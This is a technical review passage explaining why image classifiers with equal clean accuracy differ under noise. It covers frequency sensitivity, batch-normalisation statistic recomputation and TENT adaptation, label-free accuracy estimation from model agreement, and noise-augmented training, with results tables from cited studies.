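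Tests with band-limited noise, which contains only a narrow range of frequencies, don't require gradients. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports such a test on 14 people and 76 networks. People recognised objects using a band one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. Networks typically use a wider band, so noise that doesn't impair people's recognition can still cause networks to make errors. The method also works on newer systems. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), noise of equal strength lowered two models' accuracy most at the frequencies where they were most sensitive to contrast.

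### What makes networks differ?

Architecture somewhat affects which frequencies a network relies on. Among ImageNet networks with ordinary training, Krishnamachari and colleagues found Inception v3 more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high ones. But many popular convolutional networks had similarly shaped sensitivity profiles, so any difference in their accuracy on noisy images must come from something else.

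The training data also affect which frequencies a network relies on. In the same study, CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, while networks for recognising house numbers were most sensitive to low ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. This might help explain why linear trends are tighter on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but the link is conjecture.

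Godfrey and colleagues worked out why the data should matter. A convolution slides a small filter over an image, and in terms of waves this just multiplies each wave by a number. A network made only of convolutions, without the usual nonlinear steps, therefore treats each frequency separately. Training with weight decay (an ℓ2 penalty on all the weights) favours large multipliers at frequencies where the images have a lot of power and small ones elsewhere. With a single colour, a single filter per layer and one output, a network of L layers has the penalty

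λL · sum over frequencies of |b(f)|^(2/L),

where b(f) is the network's overall weight at frequency f and λ is the strength of weight decay. With one layer this is the ridge penalty. With more layers the exponent falls below 1 (for L > 2), so the penalty pushes the network harder towards using only a few frequencies.

The theory predicts that a network's sensitivity follows the spectrum of its training images, and does so more closely with greater depth or stronger weight decay. Godfrey and colleagues confirmed both predictions in ordinary, nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. As expected, networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with the low frequencies removed had a different sensitivity profile.

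The theory favours low frequencies, but Krishnamachari and colleagues found CIFAR-10 networks most sensitive to high ones. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Krishnamachari and colleagues sum the gradient's power over all waves of about the same frequency, while Godfrey and colleagues average it. There are about four times as many waves near 12 cycles as near 3, so a gradient with equal power in every wave would look flat when averaged and tilted towards high frequencies when summed.

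Weight decay is therefore a plausible reason why networks with equal clean accuracy differ in accuracy on noisy images, as the ridge penalty is for linear classifiers. But these experiments measured sensitivity to frequencies, so the link to the scatter of noisy accuracies is inferred. Pooling merges neighbouring features and can smooth away fine detail, so it might have a similar effect, but this is also conjecture.

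### Can frequency measures predict noisy accuracy?

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) compared clean accuracy with seven other measures as predictors of accuracy under distribution shift. For CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-18 and two plain convolutional networks, Conv8 and VGG-16. They pruned these networks by several methods, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights. For ImageNet, they used 28 standard networks, five ResNet-50s trained with special data augmentation, and a separate group of CLIP models.

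Four of the measures use Fourier transforms of images. The amplitude measures use a series of 100 pictures made from two test images. Every picture keeps the phases of the first image, while the amplitudes change step by step into those of the second. Phases hold most of the information about edges and shapes, so people can usually still recognise the first object at the end of the series. For the phase measures, the amplitudes stay fixed and the phases change, so the first object soon becomes unrecognisable.

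For each series, the team computed two numbers. The consistent distance is the position of the first picture that the network classifies differently from the original, so a larger number means a steadier network. The high-frequency fraction measures how much the network's predictions fluctuate from one picture to the next. "Frequency" here refers to changes along the series, not to stripes in an image. The two pixel measures apply the same fraction to series that fade one image into another, one using images from the same class and the other using images from different classes. The last measure, the Jacobian norm, is the overall size of the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels.

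The table shows the R² of each measure with noisy accuracy. The CIFAR-10 values are averages over separate fits to the three designs, and the ImageNet values cover the 33 networks other than CLIP.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10, impulse noise | CIFAR-10 after noise training, Gaussian noise | ImageNet, Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
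| Jacobian norm | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Pixel fraction, same class | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Pixel fraction, different classes | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Amplitude, high-frequency fraction | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Amplitude, consistent distance | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Phase, high-frequency fraction | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Phase, consistent distance | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

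On ImageNet, the amplitude distance predicts accuracy on Gaussian noise much better than clean accuracy does (R² of 0.93 versus 0.65). These fits don't directly measure how well the distance predicts departures from the trend between clean and noisy accuracy, but they imply a minimum. Adding a second predictor can't lower R², so clean accuracy and amplitude distance together must have an R² of at least 0.93. The distance therefore accounts for at least (0.93 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 80%, of the variation that clean accuracy leaves unexplained. However, the five networks with special augmentation are among those furthest from the trend, so the distance may mainly distinguish them from the other 28.

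None of the measures predicts accuracy on noisy images for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The amplitude distance even has the wrong sign, with steadier networks doing slightly worse on noise. One possible reason is that the CIFAR-10 series changed only the lowest 40% of frequencies, whereas the ImageNet series changed the amplitudes of all of them. Leaving the higher frequencies unchanged makes the CIFAR-10 series a poor test of whether fine detail matters. This can't be the whole reason, though, because the phase distance reaches 0.72 on ImageNet with changes to only the lowest 20%.

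The Jacobian norm's failure is a bigger problem for the covariance argument, since weak white noise should disturb a network in proportion to the size of its gradient. The scale of the network's scores may explain the failure. If a network doubles all its scores, its gradient doubles but its predictions stay the same, so the gradient needs to be compared with the gap between the top scores.

Among ordinary CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the slope relating accuracy on Gaussian noise to clean accuracy averages −1.11, so pruned networks with higher clean accuracy tended to do worse on noise. The two-feature example with linear classifiers had the same reversal. For networks trained on Gaussian noise, the slope is 0.88 and R² rises to 0.94. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found more generally that clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy better when the training and shifted images have similar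 spectra.

Robustness also varied with architecture. Without augmentation, Conv8 and VGG-16 kept more of their clean accuracy than ResNet-18 did on several middle- and high-frequency corruptions. The architectures differed less with augmentation.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) gives reasons not to treat frequency as the cause of robustness in general. It tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. No measure of frequency bias could account for generalisation across all the benchmarks, and networks that did better on high-pass-filtered pictures tended to generalise better. But the study averaged results on noise with results on many other corruptions, so it could have missed a specific link between fine detail and noise.

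Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tried to make networks more robust by directly changing which frequencies they rely on. In networks whose internal features they had matched to human brain activity, reliance on a middle band of frequencies had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness to adversarial attacks. But when they trained other networks to rely on that band, robustness didn't improve, and sometimes fell. Training networks to rely on low frequencies improved it only modestly. Adversarial attacks aren't random noise, and the filter experiments by Yin and colleagues did change accuracy on noisy images, so this result is mainly a reason not to treat the ImageNet correlation of 0.93 as cause and effect.

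### Shot noise, impulse noise and blur

Shot noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so its expected power is the same at every frequency. This is also true of impulse noise, except that it slightly reduces the image's contrast. If only power spectra mattered, both should act like Gaussian noise of the same strength.

The results of Yin and colleagues contradict this for impulse noise. The ordinary network scored 68% on shot noise and 54% on impulse noise, perhaps because the benchmark's impulse noise is stronger. But the AutoAugment network scored 78% on shot noise and 86% on impulse noise. Strength can't explain both results, so the shape of the noise distribution must matter too, as it seemed to for Tamil handwriting. Frequency alone therefore can't fully explain the scatter on impulse noise.

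Defocus blur raises a different problem. It mostly affects high frequencies, yet Miller and colleagues found a tight linear trend for it on CIFAR-10-C. The two-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose blur shrinks the second feature, the "fine detail", to a tenth of its size. Its signal and its natural variation shrink together, so nothing drowns the signal:

| Weights | Clean | White noise | Blur |
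| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| (1, 0.48) | 85.2% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| (1, 5.05) | 91.0% | 70.4% | 85.3% |
| (1, 10) | 92.1% | 64.9% | 86.3% |

Classifiers that depend on fine detail fall behind the others under noise, but under blur they only lose most of their advantage. So a corruption can be mostly high-frequency and still leave the models in the same order. Real networks don't fit this example as neatly. For the pruned CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found an R² of only 0.34 on defocus blur.

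### Fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues measured the spectrum of fog in CIFAR-10-C and found most of its power at low frequencies, as in photographs. The recipe for the fog's clouds suggests that their spectrum falls even more steeply than that of photographs. If power is proportional to 1/f², each octave contributes about the same variance, because higher octaves contain more waves. The recipe adds smaller random offsets on each finer grid, so each higher octave contributes less. This fits the covariance account of fog's tight trend, but the link is still an inference. A direct test would vary how steeply the clouds' spectrum falls while holding their strength and the loss of contrast fixed, and check whether R² changes.

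Fog can greatly reduce accuracy when networks depend on the frequencies it changes. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained ResNet-50s to classify tissue samples, fabrics and other subjects in which texture matters more than shape. These networks relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, and even the mildest fog cut accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing those frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy on fog by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, where networks relied more evenly on different frequencies, mild fog had little effect. How closely accuracy on foggy images tracks accuracy on clean ones may therefore depend on the task as well as the corruption.

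Contrast reduction is harder to explain by spatial frequency. It shrinks every wave in the image by the same factor (apart from the overall brightness), so the change it makes has the same spectrum as the image. Yet contrast isn't among the eight corruptions for which Miller and colleagues found very clean trends. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found fairly tight fits within each network design, with an average R² of 0.87 for ordinary training, but the fitted line differed between designs. Pooling the designs would loosen the fit even though none of the scatter comes from fine detail.

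Training on noise with fog's spectrum doesn't protect a network from fog. Yin and colleagues generated random noise with the same average power as fog at every frequency and added it to the CIFAR-10 training images. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on foggy images fell at every severity, from 96% to 91% at the mildest and from 74% to 46% at the strongest. They suggested that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but not coarse detail, because coarse detail holds so much of the information in photographs.

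## Why does recomputing normalisation statistics restore the linear trend?

Batch-normalised networks use averages stored during training on clean images, and these don't match the averages for noisy images. When researchers recompute the stored averages on the noisy images, networks with equal accuracy on clean images have nearly equal accuracy on noisy ones, and R² for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 rises to about 0.99.

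### Batch normalisation under noise

Batch normalisation puts the responses of every filter in a convolutional layer on a standard scale. It replaces a response x with

γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that filter's responses over all positions in a batch of images. The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β in training. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. At test time the network normally uses running averages from training instead, so that its answer for one image doesn't depend on which other images are in the batch.

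The stored values are right only if test images produce responses similar to those in training. White noise with variance s² adds s²‖w‖² to the response variance of a first-layer filter with weights w. If this quadruples the variance, the filter's normalised responses have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Most networks then set negative values to zero, which makes the mean wrong too. For bell-shaped responses centred on zero, the mean after this step is 0.40 times the standard deviation, so it doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. Later layers therefore receive inputs unlike those in training, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

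The wrong normalisation statistics can make a network misclassify most clean images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed a ResNet-50's statistics on corrupted ImageNet images and then tested the network on clean ones. With statistics from the three noise corruptions, it got 93.6% of clean images wrong on average, compared with about 24% with its original statistics. Statistics from the weather corruptions raised the error much less, to 43.7%.

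### Recomputing the statistics

The remedy is to replace the stored μ and σ² with values computed on the test images. This needs no labels and leaves the network's weights alone. It raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%, and noise gained the most:

| Corruption family | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 26.7% | 41.6% |
| Blur | 35.1% | 44.3% |
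| Weather | 46.1% | 56.2% |
| Digital | 45.6% | 58.5% |

Recomputing the statistics reduced errors in all 25 of the ordinary ImageNet networks that Schneider and colleagues tested. But when they shuffled the corruptions and severities together, the ResNet-50's error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A single mean and variance per filter can't suit noise, fog and blur at the same time.

The two-feature example from the linear theory gives some idea of why recomputing helps. Batch normalisation doesn't know the classes, so it uses each feature's total variance, including the difference between the class means. That is 2 for the first feature and 0.02 for the second. White noise of variance 0.25 raises these to 2.25 and 0.27. Dividing by the new standard deviations shrinks the second feature about 3.5 times as much as the first, and the classifiers' accuracies become:

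| Weights on the original features | Clean | Noisy, stored statistics | Noisy, recomputed statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| (1, 0.48) | 85.2% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| (1, 5.05) | 91.0% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| (1, 10) | 92.1% | 64.9% | 75.7% |
| (0, 1) | 84.1% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

Recomputing the statistics scales down the features that noise has inflated. The classifiers that rely heavily on the second feature gain most, and the first four classifiers are now within six points of one another instead of seventeen. The last classifier gains nothing, because rescaling its only feature shrinks signal and noise by the same factor. One layer of normalisation therefore repairs only part of the damage in this example, but a deep network has dozens of such layers.

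### TENT

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second step. Their method, TENT, recomputes the statistics and then adjusts γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident. It measures confidence by entropy,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Two classes at 50% each have an entropy of 0.69, while 99% against 1% has an entropy of only 0.06. For each test batch, TENT takes one small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy. Confident predictions are more often right, so this tends to reduce errors too. With a single image, the network could simply become certain of whatever it already guessed. Sharing γ and β across a whole batch guards against that, as does leaving the other 99% of the parameters fixed.

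At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, a 26-layer ResNet had an average error of 40.8% with stored statistics, 17.3% with recomputed ones and 14.3% with TENT. Most of the gain comes from recomputing the statistics. Lower entropy doesn't guarantee fewer errors. When Wang and colleagues moved a network from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, TENT increased its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

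### From a cloud to a line

Kim and colleagues studied how adaptation affects the relationship between clean and shifted accuracy. They compared seven methods on nine shifts, using a set of architectures that the paper counts as over 30 in one place and over 40 in another. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 22 convolutional architectures, from VGG-11 to ResNet-101. Without adaptation, their accuracies under Gaussian noise ranged from about 10% to 50%, even though their clean accuracies were between 92% and 95%.

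Before adaptation, R² between clean and noisy accuracy was 0.39 according to the paper's introduction and 0.18 according to its table. Recomputing the statistics raised it to 0.99, and with TENT it rounded to 1.0, so the increase is large whichever starting value is correct.

Recomputing the statistics also restores the trend for shifts other than noise. On the tumour images of Camelyon17-WILDS, where the shift comes from a new hospital, it raised R² for accuracy from 0.33 to 0.97. Hospitals prepare and scan their samples differently, so much of this shift plausibly also shows up as wrong means and variances.

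Networks adapted with different settings also fell on a common line. The team varied TENT's learning rate, the number of steps, the batch size and when the original training stopped, and R² stayed close to 1. Some of these settings lower clean accuracy a lot, and the wider range of clean accuracy will itself have raised R².

Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the adapted network, while it was adapting to the noisy images, so adaptation can move a network's point on these plots sideways as well as upwards. A high R² therefore means that the adapted network's clean accuracy predicts its noisy accuracy. Clean accuracy measured before adaptation may be a somewhat worse predictor.

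### Why the points line up

The proposed explanation is based on the linear theory of Miller and colleagues, in which all linear classifiers have accuracies that fall on the same line if a shift only rescales the class means and covariance. White noise violates this condition in pixel space, but the condition might still hold for the features that enter a network's last layer, which is linear.

Kim and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They compared the class means of clean and noisy features, and did the same for the covariances. The table gives averages across architectures for Gaussian noise, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

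| Networks | Similarity of means | Similarity of covariances | Predicted slope | Fitted slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored statistics | 0.69 ± 0.18 | 0.75 ± 0.11 | – | – |
| Recomputed statistics | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.751 ± 0.075 | 0.758 |
| TENT | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.753 ± 0.072 | 0.778 |

Before adaptation, noise moves the class means in new directions and changes the shape of the covariance, by amounts that differ between networks. After adaptation, mostly a change of scale remains. If the means grow or shrink by a factor α and the standard deviations by a factor γ (not the γ of batch normalisation), the theory predicts a slope of α/γ on the probit scale. The average predicted slope is 0.751, close to the fitted 0.758.

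This is good evidence that the rescaling account is on the right track, but it is weaker than it looks, for two reasons.

A high cosine similarity doesn't ensure that the condition holds. In the two-feature example, white noise doesn't change the class means, so their similarity is exactly 1. It changes the variances from (1, 0.01) to (1.25, 0.26), and the similarity of those covariances is 0.98. These similarities are as high as those of the adapted networks, yet two of the example's classifiers have the same clean accuracy and differ by 24 points on noisy data. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance, while the accuracy gap comes from the low-variance directions. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) examined the variances of a ResNet-20's features direction by direction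 and found that recomputing brought them closer to their clean values but didn't fully restore them.

The other difficulty is that the theorem covers many classifiers that share one set of features, whereas here each network has its own features and its own α and γ. For all the networks to lie on one line, α/γ has to be nearly the same in each. But the predicted slopes have a standard deviation of 0.075 across architectures. At 93.5% clean accuracy, that alone would scatter noisy accuracies by about 0.11 probit units. If clean accuracies still run from 92% to 95% after adaptation, R² would be only about 0.2, not 0.99. The individual estimates of α and γ may be rough and the true ratios closer together, or something else may also keep the networks on one line. Kim and colleagues say that they don't have a complete theoretical justification.

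### A tighter trend is more than higher accuracy

One could suspect that the result is trivial. Adaptation raises noisy accuracy, so perhaps all the points simply crowd up against the diagonal.

Higher accuracy doesn't by itself tighten a trend. If every network gained half a probit unit on noisy images, every point would move up by the same amount and R² would not change. To produce a line, recomputing the statistics has to help a network at 10% on noisy images far more than one at 50% with the same clean accuracy.

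The linear trend can also be tight when accuracy is much lower on noisy images than on clean ones. Under shot noise on ImageNet-C, the gap was still about 40 percentage points after adaptation, but the models' accuracies formed a clear line. In the theory, the slope α/γ can be small even when the directions match well. Conversely, a method that only reduced the spread of the noisy features, without correcting their directions, would raise accuracy but leave the models scattered around the line.

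The linear trends on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 were already tight before adaptation. Adaptation didn't raise accuracy on these shifts and sometimes lowered it, but the trends remained linear. Nado and colleagues found that it reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 62.0% to 58.3%. The stored statistics already fit these images, so re-estimating them from a small batch only adds error.

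### Networks without batch normalisation

Batch normalisation makes the problem easy to fix, but it isn't the root cause. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with two alternatives that don't need stored averages. Group normalisation computes its statistics from groups of filters within a single image, and Fixup chooses initial weights so that a network can train without normalisation. Their mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C were 72.4% and 72.0%, slightly better than the 76.7% of batch normalisation with stored statistics but much worse than the 62.2% with recomputed ones.

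The strength of the linear trend follows the same order. Without adaptation, R² for Gaussian noise is lowest with batch normalisation, higher with no normalisation (0.29 in the paper's table) and highest with layer normalisation (0.56), though still below the 0.99 of adapted networks. The similarity between clean and noisy class means rises in the same order, from 0.69 to 0.79 to 0.94. Three types are too few to establish a rule, but the rescaling account predicts this order.

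Kim and colleagues conjecture that the shift in batch-normalised networks is severe but easy to remove because it is mostly in the stored statistics. They suggest that the shift in other networks is milder but spread over all the weights. SAR, an adaptation method that works with layer normalisation, also tightened the trends on ImageNet-C, though less consistently.

It also matters where in the network the correction happens. T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier, gave an R² of 0.80 for accuracy, well short of 0.99, perhaps because the features entering the classifier remain misaligned. Nado and colleagues recomputed the statistics of only the last normalisation layer in a batch-normalised network, and the network did worse than when every layer used its stored statistics. By the last layer, the mismatches from all the earlier layers have already accumulated.

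Recomputing the mean and variance exactly undoes the effect of noise on a feature only if the noise shifts and rescales the feature's distribution without changing its shape. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) instead matches the whole distribution, percentile by percentile. For a batch-normalised ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise at severity 3 on ImageNet-C, accuracy was 27.6% with stored statistics, 45.5% with recomputed ones and 48.3% with matched percentiles. Correcting the mean and variance was therefore enough to get most of the improvement for this network. Percentile matching can also be used on networks without batch normalisation, but it doesn't always help. It raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 39.3% to 43.8% but lowered a group-normalised ResNet-50's from 54.5% to 50.9%.

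### Small batches and mild corruptions

Recomputed statistics are only as good as the batch they come from. On ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images to beat the stored statistics, and gains levelled off after 32 or so. For smaller batches they mixed the two sources:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_stored + n/(N + n) · μ_batch,

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how much weight the stored value gets, as if it came from N images. With a single test image and N = 16, the mean corruption error was 71.4%, an improvement on 76.7%. With N = 1 it was 117.8%, far worse than doing nothing.

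Small batches may matter less for the trend. Kim and colleagues used batch sizes from 1 to 256 on CIFAR-10, and the networks stayed near a common line. A bad estimate of the statistics evidently lowers clean and noisy accuracy together.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested one Wide ResNet on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy by an average of 26 points for noise, 14 for blur, 7 for digital corruptions and 5 for weather. Under the strongest impulse noise, the hardest condition, it raised accuracy from 27% to 64%, and TENT raised it to 67%. Adaptation can also do harm when there is little to correct.

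Recomputing lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions, and TENT lowered it in six. These were all mild cases of brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur, on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, such as TENT's 1.1 points on the mildest brightness change. Miller and colleagues found clean linear trends without adaptation for three of these four corruptions. So the method helps most on corruptions that lack a clean trend, and least on several that already have one. The experiment tested only one network, so it can't measure R².

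Pretraining on much more data can remove the benefit of recomputing the statistics. Schneider and colleagues compared two copies of ResNeXt-101. Recomputing lowered the mean corruption error from 66.6% to 56.7% for the copy trained only on ImageNet, but left it at about 52% for the copy first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The Instagram images may have included enough poor-quality pictures for the stored statistics to suit corrupted images too.

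### Spotting a broken trend without labels

Anyone relying on the linear trend must know whether it holds for the shift at hand. Checking this directly requires labelled images from the new conditions, which are often unavailable. Agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same prediction, can be measured without labels.

Baek and colleagues found that when neural networks' clean and shifted accuracy lie close to a line, their clean and shifted agreement do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. When the trend in accuracy is weak, so is the trend in agreement. On Camelyon17-WILDS, for example, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

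This gives a procedure for estimating accuracy on unlabelled images:

1. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on clean images and again on shifted ones. With 22 networks there are 231 pairs.
2. Plot the pairs on the probit scale and fit a line.
3. If the pairs scatter widely, don't trust the line.
4. Otherwise, put each network's clean accuracy into the equation of that line to estimate its shifted accuracy.

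For fog on CIFAR-10-C, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. This gives a network with 95% clean accuracy an estimated accuracy of 88.3% on foggy images. The line fitted to actual accuracies gives 87.4%, so the estimate made without labels is about one point higher.

For Gaussian noise the procedure fails on unadapted networks. Kim and colleagues put the average error at 10.76 points in one place and 11.99 in another. After TENT it was 2.34. The table shows average errors, in percentage points, for a refined version of the procedure that also uses each pair's own agreement:

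| Shift | Unadapted | Recomputed statistics | TENT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C, all 15 corruptions | 5.87 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100-C, all 15 corruptions | 7.22 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-C, all 15 corruptions | 5.95 | 6.09 | 4.57 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 13.46 | – | 2.27 |

ImageNet-C is the exception, because recomputing the statistics didn't improve the estimates there. A rival method based on the networks' confidence was off by only 2.63 points on the same adapted networks.

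A tight trend also helps in choosing adaptation settings, which is hard without labels to tune on. The simplest rule is to pick the version with the highest clean accuracy. For TENT on CIFAR-10-C, this rule came within 0.8 points of the best available noisy accuracy for every setting tested. On ImageNet-C, it fell 9.7 points short when used to choose the learning rate, because networks adapted with very small learning rates did not follow the trend.

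### Can agreement give false reassurance?

Relying on agreement would be dangerous if a set of networks had agreement that lies on a line but accuracy that doesn't. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) studied this case in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, using linear classifiers on the same kind of two-class Gaussian data as in the earlier theory. Each classifier's weights are a mixture of the best possible weights and a random direction, which roughly imitates training that starts from random weights and stops at different points.

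Suppose the classifier furthest from the accuracy line lies below it by δ probit units. Let x be its clean accuracy in probits, x* that of the best classifier, and m the slope of the line. The theorem then says that for some pair of classifiers, the accuracy misses push agreement off the line by at least

[2Φ(m√(x*² − x²)) − 1] · δ.

Agreement with a perfect classifier equals accuracy, so if one classifier in the set is nearly perfect, a miss in another's accuracy must also appear in their agreement. With m = 0.8, x* = 2 (97.7% accuracy) and x = 1 (84.1%), the factor in brackets is 0.83, so most of the miss carries over. The factor is smaller when the classifiers are close in clean accuracy, such as 0.48 for 95% and 92% with a slope of 0.75.

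The paper presents this as a guarantee against false positives, but the theorem as stated is weaker. Agreement can also deviate from the line because of a large change of scale or a change in the shape of the covariance. The bound covers only the part of the deviation that comes from accuracy, and it doesn't rule out the other parts cancelling that one. This could matter here because white noise changes the shape of the covariance. The proof also assumes that the set includes the best possible classifier.

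The networks without normalisation may be a real example of the problem. In the table in the paper by Kim and colleagues, these networks have an R² for Gaussian noise of 0.71 for agreement but only 0.29 for accuracy. Someone looking at agreement alone would think the accuracy trend was much stronger than it is. If the table's columns are swapped, they would instead think it was much weaker than it is.

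That second kind of error does occur. In the 2025 paper, Baek and colleagues trained many linear classifiers on the features of a single CLIP model and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For Gaussian noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement. Shot noise (0.95 and 0.84) and impulse noise (0.93 and 0.88) had smaller gaps in the same direction, and both values were 0.99 for fog. On the noisy images, feature variance was concentrated in fewer directions, which, according to the theory, makes agreement more erratic without affecting accuracy.

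All these classifiers share one set of features, and their accuracy under Gaussian noise follows a fairly tight line without any adaptation. Some of the high R² arises because their clean accuracies cover a much wider range than 92% to 95%, but the result fits the idea that much of the scatter among ordinary networks arises because noise distorts each network's features differently.

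## Does training for noise robustness help on natural shifts?

Training on noisy images can more than double a network's accuracy on noisy images while barely changing its accuracy on clean ones. On new photographs of the same kinds of objects, robustness training has brought little or no gain beyond what clean accuracy predicts. Results are better on drawings and sculptures, and mixed on photographs taken in bad weather.

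### Training on noise

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding noise to half the images in each batch. The noise was either Gaussian at a single strength, Gaussian at the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses, or generated by a second network that learns to fool the classifier. The table also includes AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image but adds no noise. As before, the noise column is calculated from published averages and is accurate to within about half a point.

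| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean | Noise corruptions | Other corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | about 27% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | about 59% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise, the benchmark's five strengths | 76.1% | about 65% | 45.2% |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | about 65% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, nearby pixels correlated | 76.1% | about 64% | 47.0% |
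| AugMix | 77.5% | about 40% | 50.4% |

Every kind of noise training in the table raises accuracy on noisy images by more than 30 points and leaves clean accuracy within 0.2 points of the ordinary network's. AugMix has the highest clean accuracy in the table, but its accuracy on noisy images is about 25 points lower than that of the best noise-trained networks.

Noise training also helped on blur, weather and digital corruptions, but only by three to five points. Training at the benchmark's noise strengths gave about six points more on noise than training at σ = 0.5, but two points less on everything else. The researchers also trained with speckle noise, which grows with a pixel's brightness, to avoid using a corruption from the test set. Speckle noise is one of the extra corruptions meant for tuning. This training raised average accuracy over all fifteen test corruptions from 39.2% to 46.4%.

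The learned noise comes from a small generator network that turns random numbers into a noise value for each pixel separately, so it can learn an unusual distribution of values but no pattern across pixels. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to cause errors, and the classifier, which learns to avoid them. The overall size of the noise stays fixed. Some images get noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier stays robust to that noise too. Without this step, accuracy on ImageNet-C is about two points lower.

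Learned noise is much more harmful than Gaussian noise of the same size, where size is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Gaussian noise of size 39 makes the ordinary network misclassify half the test images, while learned noise has the same effect at size 16.

### Two methods from 2026

In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) added noise to every image in some passes through the training data and to none in the others. They also scaled down the weight updates in the noisy passes. The table shows how often a convolutional network was trained with Gaussian noise, and its errors on CIFAR-100 and the corrupted version of that dataset.

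| Passes with noise | Clean error | Mean corruption error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.7% | 52.6% |
| Every fifth | 25.0% | 46.3% |
| Every second | 28.3% | 42.3% |
| All | 43.4% | 50.7% |

Occasional noise during training improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Noise in every second pass improved accuracy on corrupted images but reduced it on clean ones, so the training schedule can affect whether the two accuracies rise together.

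A short calculation shows what Gaussian noise does to training. If L is the network's loss on a clean image, its average loss under weak noise is approximately

L + (σ²/2) · Tr(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. Training on noise therefore penalises a loss that curves upwards steeply around the training images. Impulse noise adds another term because it pulls each pixel towards mid-grey on average. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this term as a penalty on the size of the gradient. More exactly, it is the change in loss as the image fades towards grey, which can be positive or negative. The approximation is also rough at the strengths they used, which overwrote up to 65% of the pixels.

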